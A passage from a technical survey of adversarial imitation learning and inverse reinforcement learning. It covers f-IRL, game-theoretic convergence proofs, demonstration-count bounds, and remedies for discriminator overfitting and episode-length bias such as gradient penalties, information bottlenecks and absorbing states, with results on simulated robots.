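Instead of repairing the discriminator, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, stopped using it as the reward. Their method learns a separate state-only reward $r_\theta(s)$ by reducing an $f$-divergence between the states the expert visits and the states a soft-optimal agent for $r_\theta$ would visit. With $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\theta(s)$ as these state distributions, $T$ as the number of steps and $\alpha$ as the weight on entropy, the gradient of the divergence is

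$$\nabla L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\tau\Big(\sum_t q\Big(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\Big),\ \sum_t\nabla r_\theta(s_t)\Big),\qquad q(u)=f(u)-u f'(u),$$

where $f$ is now the convex function that defines the divergence. The factor $q$ is the derivative of the divergence with respect to how often the agent visits a state. The covariance appears because a change in the reward makes a trajectory more likely if its total reward rises by more than the average. For the forward KL divergence, $q(u)=-u$, so a descent step raises the reward along trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the agent does.

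The algorithm still uses a discriminator, but only to estimate the ratio of the two distributions. The formula holds only if the agent is soft-optimal for the current reward, so the algorithm runs maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in every round and saves less computation than adversarial methods do. It also uses the trajectory probabilities of the 2008 maximum-entropy model, which are biased towards lucky outcomes.

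Ni and colleagues gave each method one demonstration, froze the reward and trained a fresh agent on it. The figures are the agent's return as a share of the expert's:

| Frozen reward from | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

The AIRL row shows little about the rewards AIRL can learn, because this SAC-based implementation had already failed at imitation, reaching 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and almost none elsewhere. The maximum-entropy row matches f-IRL, which suggests that the important step is updating a single reward against a well-trained policy, whichever divergence the gradient comes from.

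On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum-entropy IRL 145.5, compared with the 130.3 that Fu and colleagues had reported for AIRL. All three scores were less than half of the 315.5 achieved with the true reward. (The same comparison lists GAIL's score as −29.9, but that is its score in the maze; on the ant it scored −58.8.)

Ni and colleagues also tried a safer way to reuse an imperfect reward when the new task has its own reward. They learned a reward for spreading evenly over a square room, then used it as a shaping potential while an agent searched the room for a hard-to-find goal among distracting smaller rewards. This greatly improved the agent's otherwise poor performance. Because they used the learned reward only for shaping, its errors could slow the search but not change which behaviour was optimal.

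## Do alternating updates converge, and how many demonstrations do they need?

GAIL, AIRL and related methods alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. Most of the theory behind them describes the point where both are optimal, but does not show that alternating updates reach it. Game theory provides a partial answer to whether they do.

### Imitation as a game

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), treated imitation as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. The reward is a weighted average of $k$ known features between −1 and 1, with weights $w$ that are never negative and sum to 1. The learner looks for a policy $\psi$ that attains

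$$v^* = \max_\psi\min_w\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big],$$

its smallest possible advantage over the expert. Here $\psi$ may be a mixed policy, which draws one ordinary policy at random at the start and follows it throughout.

The value $v^*$ is never negative, because von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped, and for any fixed reward, the best policy does at least as well as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive and the learner outperforms the expert. Feature matching cannot achieve this, because it would also copy a driver's occasional collisions. To gain this advantage, the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad.

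Their algorithm solves for the best policy under the current weights, measures its features, and then multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger for features on which the learner did worse. The bound on the number of rounds grows like $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's grows like $k\ln k$. Going from 10 features to 100 therefore doubles the bound instead of multiplying it by 20. With 100 features and an allowed error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the bound is still about 18,700 rounds, each of which requires solving for the best policy.

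### Best responses and gradual updates

Either player can choose a best response, the best move against the opponent's latest one, or make a no-regret update. Regret is how much worse a sequence of moves did than the best single move in hindsight. A no-regret method drives the average regret per round towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Small gradient steps have this property when the losses and the set of allowed moves are convex.

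The difference shows up in a game with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*, where the expert picks *a* with probability 0.8. Suppose the learner always best-responds to the latest discriminator and begins with *a*. It then plays *a* too often and *b* too rarely, so the discriminator gives *b* the higher reward and the learner switches to *b*. Now *a* has the higher reward, and the learner switches back. It alternates forever, and even on average it fails to match the expert, because it plays each action half the time. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the same loop for a classifier trained only on its opponent's current strategy, and recommends multiplicative weights instead.

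Now let the reward accumulate. After each round, add the expert's frequency of each action minus the learner's, and let the learner best-respond to the sum:

| Round | Reward for a | Reward for b | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a (arbitrary choice) |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | b |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | a |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | a |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | a |

The mixture of these five plays is exactly 0.8 and 0.2, and both sums are back at zero. If ties go to a, the pattern repeats and the sums never exceed 0.6 in size, so after $K$ rounds the mixture is within $0.6/K$ of the expert. Adding up the differences is gradient ascent on the reward, a no-regret method.

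No single policy in the table imitates the expert, so someone who wants to use the result must store all five. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out this inconvenience in *Of Moments and Matching* and remove it with an entropy bonus. The best response is then a soft-optimal policy, which changes smoothly with the reward. This procedure is maximum-entropy IRL, which still solves the full reinforcement-learning problem after each reward update. With the same reward updates as before, the learner's probability of a rises from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.77, and continues towards 0.8.

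Swamy and colleagues call this arrangement, in which the reward changes gradually and the policy is a best response, the dual approach. The primal approach swaps these roles. They classify GAIL as primal, although in practice its discriminator also takes limited steps. For finite problems with an unrestricted policy class, they proved that both approaches get close to equilibrium in a number of rounds polynomial in the horizon and the required accuracy, and logarithmic in the numbers of states and actions.

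Their practical dual method, AdRIL, keeps a record much like the table above. In its simplest form, expert samples have reward 1, samples from earlier learner policies have a small negative reward, and everything else has reward 0. It outperformed GAIL on all the simulated control tasks they tried.

### When neither player solves its problem fully

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that covers gradual updates on both sides. Write $J(\pi,r)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ under $r$, and let $r_k$ and $\pi_k$ be the choices in round $k$. For the mixture $\bar\pi$ of all $K$ policies and the true reward $r$,

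$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\ \le\ \max_{r'}\frac1K\sum_k\big[J(\pi_E,r')-J(\pi_k,r')\big]\ =\ \frac1K\sum_k\big[J(\pi_E,r_k)-J(\pi_k,r_k)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_r}{K}.$$

The first step holds because the true reward is one of the candidates for $r'$. The second uses the definition of the reward's regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_r$. The remaining average measures how far the learner fell short of the expert under the rewards it faced. If that shortfall and the reward's average regret both go to zero, so does the imitation gap.

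The learner therefore never has to find an optimal policy. It only has to do as well as the expert on average, a weaker requirement than in earlier analyses, and this can greatly reduce exploration. The learner meets this requirement easily in the flipping game. The failure there comes from the reward, whose regret stays at 1.6 per round when rewards range from −1 to 1.

This guarantee applies to the mixture, but practitioners usually keep the last policy, which can differ from it. In the two-action game, let $p$ be the learner's probability of a and $g$ the extra reward for a. Gradient steps of size 0.1 add $0.1g$ to $p$ and $0.1(0.8-p)$ to $g$. The pair $(p, g)$ circles the solution, and its distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step until $p$ reaches 0 or 1. The average of $p$ still approaches 0.8, but $p$ itself keeps swinging. An entropy bonus damps the motion, so both settle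 at $p=0.8$ and $g=\ln 4$.

Neural networks also violate the convexity assumption. In Ren and colleagues' GAIL-style runs, the gap between expert and learner, as measured by the current discriminator, could rise during the first 100,000 environment steps because the reward kept changing while the learner was still improving on the previous one.

### One policy step for each reward step

A more specific convergence result comes from Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. They keep the maximum-entropy objective, the likelihood of the demonstrations, but replace the full solve with a single improvement:

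```
choose initial reward parameters θ and policy π
repeat K times
    compute the soft values Q of the current policy π under r_θ
    π ← the policy with probabilities proportional to exp(Q)
    draw one demonstration and run π for one trajectory
    θ ← θ + α × (Σ γ^t ∇r_θ along the demonstration
                 − Σ γ^t ∇r_θ along the learner's trajectory)
```

$Q$ holds the values of the current policy, so one improvement does not generally make $\pi$ soft-optimal. The learner average in the gradient is therefore biased. The proof shows that the bias dies away if the reward changes slowly enough. Let $e_k$ be the largest difference between the current policy's soft values and those of the soft-optimal policy. Then

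$$e_k \le \gamma\,e_{k-1} + 2L\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the soft-optimal values change with the reward parameters. Each improvement shrinks the old error by a factor of $\gamma$, and each reward update adds a little new error. With $\gamma=0.9$ and at most 0.01 of new error per round, the total settles at 0.1 or below. A bad initial policy loses 90% of its error in 22 rounds, or in 230 rounds if $\gamma=0.99$.

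Zeng and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. The average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then both fall like $1/\sqrt K$. Getting the squared gradient below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ policy updates and as many reward updates. A small gradient means only that the reward is near a stationary point, which may be a poor solution if the reward is a neural network. If the reward is linear in features, the likelihood is concave, so every stationary point is a global optimum.

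The theorem assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters and that, under any policy, the starting state's influence on the state distribution decays at a geometric rate. A robot that falls over and cannot get up violates the second condition unless the environment resets it. The algorithm also uses exact soft values, which are available only in small problems. The experiments replaced them with a few SAC updates.

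Each method in those experiments had one demonstration, and the returns are averages over six random seeds:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state-only reward | Maximum likelihood, state-action reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,593 | 20 | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,098 | −2 | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 |
| Walker | 5,344 | −14 | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 |
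| Ant | 5,926 | 760 | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 |
| Humanoid | 5,351 | 78 | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 |

Maximum likelihood clearly beats GAIL here but scores close to f-IRL, the method of Ni and colleagues. On three of the five tasks, f-IRL beats one of the two maximum-likelihood versions. According to Zeng and colleagues, the published f-IRL results also came from a single-loop implementation, though one without a convergence proof. None of the runs fully solved the reinforcement-learning problem for each reward update, so the table does not show how much the shortcut reduces accuracy.

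On the ant with disabled legs, a new policy trained on the state-only maximum-likelihood reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL's reward and 320 for the true reward. Again, the learned reward is useful for training but falls well short of the true reward.

### What an error bound leaves out

Convergence is of limited use if there are too few demonstrations to determine the expert's behaviour. Swamy and colleagues' analysis seems to show that adversarial methods have a large advantage when demonstrations are scarce. In their terms, a "moment" is the average of a function under a policy. GAIL-like methods match reward moments, which are averages over the states the learner visits. Cloning matches action-value moments on the expert's states. If the learner solves its game to within $\epsilon$, its imitation gap over $T$ steps is at most of order $\epsilon T$ for reward moments and $\epsilon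 T^2$ for cloning, and both rates are tight.

The two values of $\epsilon$ measure different things, however. Suppose an expert walks beside a cliff for 100 steps, and the learner steps off at the start with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes. On average, it spends about 10% of its steps at the bottom, so the reward mismatch is about 0.1 per step, and the loss is $0.1\times100=10$. On the expert's states, its error is 0.1 on one step out of 100, or 0.001 on average, and $0.001\times100^2$ is again 10. The policy and its loss are the same in both calculations, but cloning's training error understates the damage. The bound also doesn't determine how many demonstrations either method needs to avoid the mistake.

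Swamy and colleagues also show that matching rewards can be exponentially harder as a search problem, because the learner must consider whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time.

### Counting demonstrations

Foster and colleagues proved their bound on the number of demonstrations cloning needs by analyzing whole trajectories. For a deterministic expert, the logarithmic loss controls the probability that the learner deviates from the expert anywhere in an episode. A deviation can lose at most the episode's total reward, so the bound does not depend on the horizon when that total has a fixed range.

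*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the first bound for adversarial imitation with general function classes. Its algorithm, OPT-AIL, collects one new trajectory per round and updates the reward with a no-regret method. It then fits a value function to all the stored trajectories, with a bonus for optimistic values to encourage exploration. As in Ren and colleagues' proof, the imitation gap splits into the reward player's error and the policy player's error.

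*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) presents MB-AIL, which also learns the environment's dynamics. MB-AIL keeps every dynamics model that fits the observed transitions almost as well as the best one, then picks the policy and model that together give the highest predicted return under the current reward. Its bounds are tighter when returns vary less.

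Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, add two penalties to the game. One keeps the policy near a reference policy. The other is a quadratic penalty on the reward and follows LS-IQ, a method that learns one value function in place of a separate reward and policy. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, has an error of order $1/K+1/N$ after $K$ episodes with $N$ demonstrations. This error is a gap in the penalised game, and they state that it does not imply the same rate for the ordinary imitation gap.

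The table gives the leading terms, without constants and logarithmic factors. For the imitation gap, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. $c_\pi$, $c_r$, $c_Q$ and $c_P$ are the logarithms of the number of candidate policies, rewards, value functions and dynamics models, with a suitable substitute for infinite classes. $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's return, $\sigma^2$ is a similar variance for the policies involved, and $d$ measures how hard the environment is to explore.

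| Method | Source | Quantity brought below $\epsilon$ | Demonstrations | Episodes in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | Foster and colleagues | Imitation gap | $c_\pi/\epsilon$ | 0 |
| Cloning, stochastic expert | Foster and colleagues | Imitation gap | $\sigma_E^2c_\pi/\epsilon^2$ | 0 |
| OPT-AIL | Xu and colleagues | Imitation gap | $c_r/\epsilon^2$ | $T^2d\,(c_r+c_Q)/\epsilon^2$ |
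| MB-AIL | Li and colleagues | Imitation gap | $\sigma_E^2c_r/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2d\,c_P/\epsilon^2$ |
| Dually Regularized AIL | Zhou and colleagues | Gap in the penalised game | proportional to $1/\epsilon$ | proportional to $1/\epsilon$ |

For an error of 0.01, $1/\epsilon$ is 100 and $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000, so the last row looks far better than the two above it. The improvement comes from the curvature that the penalties add. When the reward maximises a linear function, an error $e$ in the data causes a loss proportional to $e$, but a quadratic penalty of strength $\alpha$ makes the loss proportional to $e^2/\alpha$. Averages over $N$ demonstrations have errors of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the loss with the penalty shrinks as $1/N$.

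But the penalties also change the problem. One natural way to bring the ordinary imitation gap below $\epsilon$ is to shrink the penalties in proportion to $\epsilon$. The required number of demonstrations grows like $1/(\alpha\epsilon)$ for small $\alpha$, so with this shrinking it again grows like $1/\epsilon^2$.

Li and colleagues also proved lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat. For stochastic experts, the number of demonstrations must grow as $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$, so MB-AIL has the best possible dependence on accuracy and variance. Their lower bound on environment episodes contains the factor $e^{-N}$, which is 0.00005 at ten demonstrations, so the bound doesn't show that practice is necessary unless demonstrations are very scarce.

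### The adversarial objective as maximum likelihood

In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call min-max IRL, the task is to choose the reward under which the demonstrations come closest to the soft-optimal value. They proved in May 2026 that, with an entropy bonus, this objective is much closer to maximum likelihood than it appears.

For a soft-optimal policy without discounting, $\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]-V(s_t)$. Adding this up over an episode relates the negative log-likelihood to the min-max loss:

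$$-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t) \;=\; \underbrace{J^*(r)-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}} \;+\; \sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the soft-optimal value and the last sum includes a term for the starting state. Each term in that sum measures luck, meaning how much better the state that came up was than the average one. With unlimited demonstrations, luck averages out and the two losses are equal. With finite data, they are equal if the start and all transitions are deterministic, since luck is then always zero.

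In a random environment, the same data can affect the losses very differently. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to a red or blue room whatever it does, and seven of ten demonstrations end in the red one. Any learner reaches the red room half the time, so the min-max gradient for a "red room" reward is +0.2 for every policy, and the reward rises until it hits a limit. The likelihood depends only on the expert's actions, so the coin flips don't affect it. The excess reward is harmless here, but it would distort behaviour if the agent could also choose to enter red rooms elsewhere.

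Zeng and colleagues' algorithm uses the same difference of averages, so on a fixed dataset from a random environment it follows the min-max loss despite its name. An advantage of the min-max loss is that it is convex with linear rewards, while the exact likelihood generally is not when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the likelihood to use demonstrations more efficiently when transitions are random, but no one knows whether an algorithm can combine that efficiency with convexity.

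For a reward with $m$ linear weights and deterministic dynamics, they show that the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories falls like $m/N$, provided that some reward in the class explains the expert. Cloning has the same rate with a policy built from $m$ features. The guaranteed bound on the imitation gap shrinks more slowly, like the square root of the divergence. On the 0-to-1 scale, a divergence of 0.02 guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.1.

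The equivalence does not cover GAIL's reward penalty, and it requires an entropy bonus, which most of Ho and Ermon's GAIL runs did not use. Where the equivalence holds, training with the adversarial objective extracts no more information from demonstrations than maximizing the likelihood does. IRL still differs from cloning because it considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some allowed reward in this environment, rather than every policy the network can represent.

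### What remains of the advantage over cloning

That restriction can help. Suppose a maze has 1,000 cells and four possible moves, and the expert always takes the same optimal route from each cell to one unknown goal. There are 1,000 candidate rewards, so $c_r=\ln 1000\approx6.9$. Without a map, cloning with an unrestricted policy has to consider every assignment of moves to cells, so $c_\pi=1000\ln4\approx1{,}386$. Ignoring constants, 1,000 demonstrations give a bound of $\sqrt{6.9/1000}\approx0.08$ for OPT-AIL and 1.39 for cloning. The cloning bound is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

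A learner with the map could work out the optimal policy for each goal and restrict cloning to those 1,000 policies, which would give a bound of 0.007, better than either. Practice in the environment helps here because it supplies the map. This matches Li and colleagues' finding that demonstrations help with the reward and interaction helps with the dynamics. Real policy networks generalise across similar states, so cloning will usually do better than the unrestricted count suggests.

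For deterministic experts, the comparison reverses in cloning's favor if the policy class is no more complex than the reward class. Cloning's bound is $c/N$, which is smaller than OPT-AIL's $\sqrt{c/N}$ whenever either bound is informative. Xu and colleagues list a worse rate for cloning than for their own method, but they use the worst case for cloning, with a separate policy for every time step.

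An adversarial method has a proven advantage over cloning in that setting. Li and colleagues' survey of earlier results covers small problems with a deterministic expert whose policy may change at every step. On these problems, cloning needs demonstrations in proportion to the episode length $T$. MB-TAIL, an adversarial algorithm that also practises in the environment, needs them in proportion to $\sqrt T$, which means ten times fewer for 100-step episodes.

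Foster and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the policy class, even a learner that can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches cannot beat cloning. This leaves open whether adversarial methods can, because they may practise for many more episodes than they have demonstrations.

In experiments, the advantage over cloning is clearest when demonstrations are scarce. With a single demonstration, cloning scored at most 13% of the expert's return in Zeng and colleagues' tests, while both versions of the maximum-likelihood method scored at least 78% on every task. In Swamy and colleagues' tests, cloning matched the expert once it had enough data, but AdRIL needed far fewer demonstrations on HalfCheetah.

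## Why does adversarial training fail in practice, and what helps?

Proofs of convergence assume that the reward changes slowly. In practice, the discriminator is a neural network trained on a handful of demonstrations, and it can often tell the expert from the learner almost perfectly after a few updates, long before the learner has improved.

### When the discriminator is too accurate

Suppose the state is a single number, the expert stays at 0, and the learner moves between 1 and 3. A discriminator can place a sharp boundary at 0.5 and output nearly zero for everything beyond it. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is then close to zero at both 1 and 3, so moving from 3 to 1 barely changes the reward even though it brings the learner closer to the expert. More generally, if two distributions do not overlap, the best discriminator classifies every sample correctly and its gradient is zero almost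 everywhere (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018, *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*).

A gradient penalty limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change. It adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla \ell(\hat x)\rVert-k)^2\big],\qquad \hat x=\epsilon\,x_E+(1-\epsilon)\,x_\pi,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between an expert sample and a learner sample, and $k$ is the target slope, usually 0 or 1. With a slope of 1, the log-odds in the example could be $1-x$. The reward is then 0.13 at 3, 0.69 at 1 and 1.31 at the expert's position, so every move towards the expert earns more.

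Spectral normalisation has a similar aim. It divides each weight matrix in the discriminator by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. With the usual activation functions, the slope of the whole network is then at most 1 everywhere, whereas the penalty acts only at the sampled points. (The quadratic penalty in Zhou and colleagues' theory limits the size of the reward and need not make it smooth.)

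Peng and colleagues instead restrict how much information the discriminator receives. An encoder turns each input $x$ into a Gaussian distribution $E(z|x)$ over codes, and the discriminator classifies a random draw $z$ from it. Training enforces

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(E(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))\big]\le I_c,$$

averaged over expert and learner samples. The left side is an upper bound on the information that the code carries about the input. Separating two equally common classes without error takes one bit, or 0.69 in natural-log units. Peng and colleagues set $I_c=0.5$, which makes perfect classification impossible. The weight on this constraint rises when the code carries too much information and falls when it carries less than the limit. Fixed weights did worse: small ones gave ordinary GAIL results, and large ones sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

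The test of the bottleneck used a simulated humanoid that had to copy motion-capture clips. Each adversarial method learned from a single clip of about 100 samples, while behavioral cloning learned from 10,000 samples from a trained policy. The table shows the average joint-rotation error in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
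| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on the inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck at least halved GAIL's error on every motion except running. However, the experiments used only three random seeds, and some of the improvement came from the network design, since an older design without any of these remedies had an error of 1.33 on the backflip. Peng and colleagues combined the two remedies because the bottleneck guards against vanishing gradients and the penalty against exploding ones. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) cites a proof that gradients can explode in GAIL when the policy is deterministic.

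The same remedies can improve a learned reward. Peng and colleagues trained AIRL in a maze with two internal walls, then used the frozen reward to train new agents in the mirror image of that maze. With AIRL's reward, the new agents scored about 0, with or without a gradient penalty. They scored 74 with the bottleneck and 157 with both the bottleneck and the penalty, compared with the expert's 153. However, agents scored 62 when the encoder had no information limit, and scores varied by more than 30 between runs, so the limit may have contributed little in this maze.

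### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Even an untrained discriminator can steer the learner, because the reward formula may have a fixed sign. Suppose $D$ is 0.5 for everything, so it contains no information about the expert. The undiscounted totals still depend on how long the episode lasts:

| Reward | $D$ | Per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.5 | 0.693 | 13.9 | 69.3 |
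| $\log D$ | 0.5 | −0.693 | −13.9 | −69.3 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 0.1 | −2.20 | −43.9 | −219.7 |

The learner earns zero after an episode ends, so the first formula, whose rewards are positive, encourages it to prolong the episode, while the second, whose rewards are negative, encourages it to end the episode. AIRL's log-odds reward is zero at $D=0.5$ but negative early in training, when the discriminator recognises most learner samples.

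In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They trained a simulated hopping robot on GAIL's reward with $D$ fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations. Its return reached about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and better than behavioural cloning. An episode ends when this robot falls over, so a reward for surviving already helps it learn the task. Some of GAIL's success on walking robots may therefore come from the reward formula rather than the demonstrations, though its success on HalfCheetah cannot, because those episodes all have the same length.

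The bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from A to B, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, GAIL's reward gives the expert's route a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The matching theory does not predict this because it assumes every policy has the same total of discounted visits, but a policy whose episodes end early has a smaller total.

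Their correction restores the equal totals. When an episode ends, the learner enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. An extra input marks it: the marker is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other inputs are 0 there. Both the demonstrations and the learner's episodes get these extra steps, unless a time limit cut the episode off. The return from the last real step $T$ onwards becomes

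$$r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r(s_{\text{abs}}).$$

With $D=0.5$ everywhere and $\gamma=0.99$, GAIL's reward now gives every episode a discounted total of 69.3, whether it ends after 20 steps or 100. If the expert finishes sooner than the learner, the absorbing state is more common in the demonstrations, so $D$ is high there and finishing earns more reward. If the learner keeps falling over and the expert doesn't, $D$ is low there and falling earns less. Kostrikov and colleagues found it more stable to learn the absorbing state's value from the added steps than to calculate it directly with the formula.

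### Reusing old experience

The absorbing state is one half of Discriminator-Actor-Critic. The other half is a replay buffer, a store of past steps that both the discriminator and the policy reuse:

```
add absorbing-state steps to the demonstrations
repeat
    run π for one episode, add absorbing-state steps, store it in the buffer
    for each step of the episode
        update D on a batch of demonstrations and a batch from the buffer,
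            with a gradient penalty
    for each step of the episode
        draw a batch from the buffer
        compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) with the current D
        update π and its value estimates
```

The buffer mixes samples from every policy so far, so the discriminator compares the expert with that mixture rather than with the current policy. Importance weights would correct this, but the densities are hard to estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore left the weights out and found that the algorithm still worked well.

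With four demonstrations and ten random seeds, Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average, and outperformed it on every simulated robot within the first million steps. A second test used a simulated arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. GAIL's reward without the absorbing state failed completely, while the corrected method learned quickly.

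*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) explains why discriminator overfitting is more dangerous when an algorithm reuses experience. An overfitted reward has narrow peaks at the expert's samples. If the algorithm adds up rewards along whole trajectories, the other rewards dilute each peak. Methods with a replay buffer usually learn each value estimate from the estimate at the next step, which copies the peaks into the value function, and the policy then overfits to them.

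In Blondé and colleagues' experiments with a replay buffer, the learner earned almost no reward without a gradient penalty. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly, and adding noise to the expert labels helped more, but both versions stayed far below the expert. With the penalty, the learner came close to the expert. When they trained only on fresh trajectories, as GAIL does, the learner reached its best performance without the penalty, and on two robots it got there sooner. Normalising returns with running averages, a common way to handle rewards of changing scale, hurt performance on two robots. They attribute this to averages that still contain rewards from outdated discriminators.

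### Differences that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the learner's samples to tell them apart. If a demonstration video has a grey floor and the simulator renders a blue one, the discriminator can classify every frame by the floor's color alone. The learner can't change the floor, so its reward stays low whatever it does.

An information bottleneck discourages the discriminator from encoding details that do little to help it distinguish demonstrations from the policy's behavior. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to run from video frames of 64 by 64 pixels, and only the version with the bottleneck succeeded. Its discriminator was most sensitive to connected patches around the character, while GAIL's sensitivity was less structured. The videos came from synthetic scenes, so this is only modest evidence about real footage.

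Changing the discriminator's inputs is a more direct remedy. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) uses the differences between successive states so that the discriminator can't memorise the expert's states. It also limits adversarial training to ten passes, after an earlier stage has produced a good policy. In traffic simulation, *DecompGAIL* (2025) reports that interactions among neighbouring vehicles can mislead the discriminator about the vehicle it is scoring. A gradient penalty improved the standard method only modestly, because it makes the discriminator smoother but doesn't remove the irrelevant inputs.

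### A comparison of half a million agents

Each of these papers tested its own remedy with its own settings, so they are hard to compare. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents. Their ten tasks used five walking or running robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from people. They used 11 demonstrations for every task and kept only every twentieth step.

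The first sweep trained more than 120,000 agents, with values for 57 settings chosen at random. After removing the clearly poor options, a second sweep varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 agents. Each agent's score was its average return during training, which favours agents that learn quickly. For each option, Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is about the best score someone could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

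The absorbing state was crucial when episode lengths varied. Adding it removed the large advantage that $-\log(1-D)$ otherwise had over the other rewards on tasks where longer episodes are better. Methods with a replay buffer needed far fewer environment steps than PPO. Pretraining the policy by behavioral cloning helped very little, because the untrained discriminator and value estimates quickly spoiled it. AIRL's $\log\pi$ term hurt performance, mainly with SAC, which may explain why the SAC-based AIRL in Ni and colleagues' comparison failed even at imitation.

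Whether the observations were rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and which data those statistics were computed from, often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The best option differed between tasks, and rescaling could help a lot or hurt.

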